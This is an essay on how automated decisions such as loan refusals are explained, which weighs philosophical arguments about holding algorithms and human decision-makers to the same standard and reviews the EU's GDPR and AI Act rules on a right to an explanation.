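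Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a system's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and they think that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system. They quote Páez in support, but he also argues that knowing only which inputs go with which outputs "falls short" of what explainable AI is meant to achieve. People need to know something about how the model works to judge whether a pattern in past cases will continue when the patients or the equipment change. Páez thinks that changing the inputs and watching the outputs, as the method in the apartment example does, supports only weak generalisations.

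Hatherley and colleagues also ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons all the time. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban post-hoc explanations for being unfaithful, but Hatherley and colleagues also give an example in which unfaithfulness does harm. A manager rejects a proposal and says there is no money for it, when he is really worried about what it would do to his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but if an employee believes him and spends a month finding the money, he will still reject it.

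## What explanation is owed to a person affected by a decision?

Someone who is refused a loan is in much the same position as that employee, because she will act on whatever reason the bank gives her. Suppose Nadia asks a bank for €10,000. The bank's neural network estimates a 14 percent chance that she will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 percent. Nadia has worked for the same employer for nine years, but she left the box for years in the job blank, and the bank's software stored it as 0. For applicants like her, the estimate falls by one percentage point for each year in the job, up to five years, and rises by half a point for every €1,000 of existing debt. If she had entered her nine years, the estimate would have been 14 − 5 = 9 percent, and she would have got the loan.

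The bank could explain its refusal from any of Dennett's three stances.

| Stance | Explanation | What Nadia could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Currents in the bank's processors left the memory cells that hold the result in a particular state | Nothing, unless a hardware fault had altered her record |
| Design | The form's software turns a blank into 0, the network combines 200 inputs using the attached weights, and a final rule refuses any result above 0.10 | Hire an expert, who might find a fault that affects other applicants too |
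| Intentional | The system took her to be new in her job, expects such people to default more often, and aims to avoid defaults | Prove that she has worked there for nine years |

The intentional explanation is the shortest and most useful to her, but only because the bank chose to mention her job. The bank could have told her just as truthfully that she would have got the loan with €8,000 less debt, since 14 − 4 = 10. She might then have spent two years paying off the debt without learning about the blank box.

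### The argument against a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue from three premises that people in Nadia's position should normally get an intentional-stance explanation.

1. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, and nobody asks them to describe the brain processes behind those reasons.
2. Those processes are about as hidden as the workings of a neural network, and the reasons people give often misdescribe them.
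3. A system that takes over a decision from a person should meet the standard that the person had to meet, unless some relevant difference justifies another.
4. An explanation of an algorithm's decision should therefore cite something like reasons, in preference to describing the tool's "architectural innards".

The first premise fits both ordinary life and official decisions. If Mary stays home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, a record of her brain states would not explain her choice any better. A judge explaining a criminal sentence gives the considerations that mattered and how much weight each had. Too much detail can even make a decision harder to understand.

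For the second premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker is unlikely to give appearance as the reason. Research also suggests that hostile publicity about a case affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent.

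The third premise allows a higher standard for algorithms if they differ from people in a relevant way. Zerilli and colleagues consider several possible differences. One algorithm may affect millions of people, but so may a supreme court, and they think the standard should depend on how much is at stake rather than on who decides. Nobody can punish an algorithm for a bad decision, but they argue that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which an algorithm doesn't have. They concede that a stricter standard would probably be justified if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

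Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but dispute the form it should take. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule could exclude a system that decides better than a human because it fails a standard the human was never held to.

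### Why judges seem easier to understand

Eric Loomis, an American, pleaded guilty in 2013 to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. He received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed on the ground that the algorithm was proprietary, so he could not find out how it had reached that rating. People seldom make this complaint about judges' own methods, and *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested one possible reason.

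In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, participants considered either a human expert or an algorithm doing the same job. They rated how well they understood the decision-making process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
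|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good is a job applicant's video interview? | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm before they tried to explain anything. Trying to explain removed most of that difference, because it lowered their ratings for the judge far more than their ratings for the algorithm. The pattern was similar for radiologists, but people still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.8 higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

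Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. After trying to explain the judge's method, the first group lowered their rating of the judge by 1.38 points and the second by only 0.48. The message made no significant difference to the drop for the algorithm. In another experiment, having participants think about how they differed from a radiologist reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

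These results support part of the second premise, that people overrate their understanding of human decisions. But the ratings measure how well people think they understand a process, so they cannot show that judges and algorithms are equally hard to understand. They also do not show which standard should change. Someone who discovers that she cannot explain how judges assess risk may decide to expect less of algorithms or more of judges.

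### When reasons are not enough

Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), argues that for someone to judge whether a decision was justified, the explanation should be short enough to understand and should let them predict what the system will do with other inputs with accuracy well above chance. It need not be complete, or even faithful to how the system computes its answer.

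His best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case, showed that the network was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. In intentional terms, the network believed that snow indicated a wolf. People can see that this is a bad reason without knowing the network's weights. Short explanations can also predict well. One American tool for estimating whether offenders will reoffend used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its output from two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

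Beliefs and desires matter less to this account than its defenders suggest. In one of the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done 10 percent or less of her driving at night. The explanation doesn't mention what the system believes or wants. Zerilli allows that an explanation in other terms would serve if it were as short and predicted as well. He mainly prefers brief, predictive explanations to complete ones.

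He also accepts that some cases call for the design stance. An intentional explanation may fail to predict what the system does. The system may be so simple that it hardly makes a decision, in which case people can reasonably expect a full account of it. Engineers need to know how a system works to repair a malfunction or improve its performance.

Sometimes people know a system's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. A medical system linked asthma to a higher chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A doctor who sent these patients home because of that correlation would endanger them. Zerilli thinks this case calls for a deeper explanation, but the missing fact was about hospitals, and nobody could have found it by examining the network alone. He adds that nobody yet has an explanation at any level for some odd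 correlations.

Zerilli's willingness to give up faithfulness causes more trouble when a decision's legality depends on which factor the system used. Suppose a bank's network relies on postcode, which is closely correlated with ethnic origin in the bank's records. An explanation that cited ethnic origin would predict many of the network's decisions correctly. Zerilli says of a similar case that the explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would draw attention to a real correlation. That is fair when the explanation makes a system look worse than it is, but the same correlation could let a bank cite postcode when its network used ethnic origin. Checking the explanation's predictions for ordinary applicants would not reveal the substitution. Someone would have to test applicants who don't fit the correlation, or examine the network's internal workings.

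### A faulty sensor and an unreadable feature

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. One starts from the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A sensor on the Boeing 737 Max sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down in response. From the intentional stance, we would say the system believed the nose was too high and acted accordingly. That explanation is correct, but it omits the design's reliance on a single sensor, which mattered most to anyone who wanted to prevent another crash.

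Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that human conduct sometimes calls for a design explanation too, such as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear at strangers. But brains are so complex that we often can't give such explanations, whereas engineers can usually say more about how an algorithm works and can change it more easily. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should demand more of algorithms by default, because people are responsible for their design, although other considerations can override this default.

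Nadia's case has the same structure on a small scale. She can learn from the intentional explanation which false belief to correct, but the bank can't learn from it that every applicant who leaves that box blank will have the same problem. Zerilli's exception for malfunctions already covers this, so the crash refutes only the claim that intentional explanations are always enough. The bank may also owe different explanations to different people, because Nadia needs to know what to correct and an inspector needs to know why the mistake happened.

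The other argument concerns networks that nobody can interpret. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine one that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a combination of pixel values such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

They see no way to express this as a belief about dogs. A separate program might approximate it in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful. They conclude that only a design explanation remains.

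A follower of Dennett can answer that a belief need not match any single feature inside the network. The description "it takes this to be a dog" may predict what the system does next, however the system recognised the dog. The argument also gives little reason to send Nadia the formula, since she would gain nothing from it if experts cannot say what it represents. The formula could still help an expert test the network, so the argument is again about what inspectors should see.

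### What the hidden part might contain

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that algorithms are at least as transparent as people. He argues that this doesn't make it wrong to demand more of algorithms, because the nature of the hidden processes also matters. He says these processes are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe in people, whereas in AI systems they change quickly and vary with the training data and instructions. He gives the extreme example of a system that turns the universe into paper clips, a choice he thinks no hidden process in a person would produce.

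Hill's other example is discrimination. He writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may find new ways to discriminate and new means of hiding them. Most people can guess that a loan officer might favour applicants who dress well, but they wouldn't think to ask whether a network marks down people who fill in the form at three in the morning, even if most of them are night-shift workers.

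Hill is right that equal opacity does not imply equal risk, but his comparison could also favour an algorithm. If twenty banks used the same network for ten years, and researchers tested it on millions of invented applicants, its behaviour might be better known than that of the banks' several thousand loan officers. Hill allows for this when he says there might be no relevant difference if people had observed one kind of opaque AI for long enough. A fuller letter to Nadia would hardly reduce whatever risk the hidden part of a network poses, because only someone who can compare many applicants could find the effect on night-shift workers.

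### Living up to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the second premise. He accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact, but says that giving a reason changes how they behave later. Defenders of the premise often cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants choose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter then hands them the wrong photograph. Most don't notice, and explain a choice they never made. In follow-up experiments, participants who saw the same pair again tended to choose the face they had defended. In similar research on political opinions, some participants who received false feedback about their own answers adopted the new view and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

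Social pressure also pushes people to act on the reasons they give. A recruiter who says that she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with even less. So even if her stated reason was inaccurate, it can influence her next decision. A program's explanation of a network has no such effect on the network. If the explanation gives age as the reason when the network relied on ethnic origin, the network will keep relying on ethnic origin until somebody intervenes.

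Zerilli argued that a machine's reasons might be more reliable than a person's, because a parole officer can have a secret interest in releasing a friend and a network can't. Peters replies that people try to live up to what they say, which partly makes up for such motives. He knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions, and he claims only that people are sometimes more transparent.

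This effect helps the next applicant more than it helps Nadia. If a loan officer refused her because of her clothes but told her the reason was her short time in the job, applying that reason consistently to later applicants would not make his explanation to her true. Peters also compares one person with one system, whereas most lenders are organizations. A bank can supply the commitment that a network lacks by publishing its reasons, checking the network's decisions against them, and retraining or overruling the network when they differ.

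### Does a network have reasons at all?

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects an assumption behind the comparison, that methods for explaining a network reveal its reasons. On one view, reasons are states that cause or dispose someone to act. Graff finds it unclear how a network's states could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. On another view, giving someone's reason means showing why the decision seemed good from that person's perspective. Whoever gives the reason must be able to answer questions about why one thing should count in favour of another, and the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks that networks and the methods for explaining them fail these conditions, and would call the explanations these methods produce causal.

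The difference would show if Nadia asked a second question, such as why a short time in a job should count against her. A loan officer can say that new employees are often the first to lose their jobs, and she can dispute that or say that her contract protects her. A program that varies the inputs can report only that the estimate changes. A bank could add a chatbot to explain the network's estimate, but Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows that a sensible answer may describe something that never happened.

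Zerilli can reply that he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs, only that something plays a similar part in predicting them. That answers Graff as far as prediction goes, but it doesn't give Nadia anyone to argue with. Graff also warns that talk of a system's reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on the system too much. A bank can easily avoid this by telling Nadia, "You would have got the loan if our records had shown five years in your job." That is as useful to her as "the system believed that you were new", and it doesn't suggest that anyone weighed her case.

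### What European law requires

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general legal right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. The European Union has nonetheless created such a right in two laws.

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit inadequate.

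The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

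Like Zerilli and colleagues, the Court put intelligibility ahead of completeness when it considered the form of the explanation. But the words "actually applied" seem to mean that an explanation must do more than predict decisions accurately. An explanation that cited postcode when the network had used ethnic origin would fail that test, however many decisions it predicted correctly. Under the procedure for trade secrets, an authority may also examine material that the customer never sees, much as an inspector might need to examine the bank's software.

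The ruling does not fully protect Nadia against a badly chosen explanation. The Court had in mind statements such as "With €8,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", which would leave the error in place. Another right under Article 15, to a copy of the data that the bank holds about her, would help her more. She would then see that the bank had wrongly recorded her time with her employer as 0 years.

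The other right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person affected considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes with the help of a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

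Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Nadia could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is not in the chapter that contains those duties. The bank could answer that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. She would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

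Until then she can use the GDPR, even if a bank employee signed the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.
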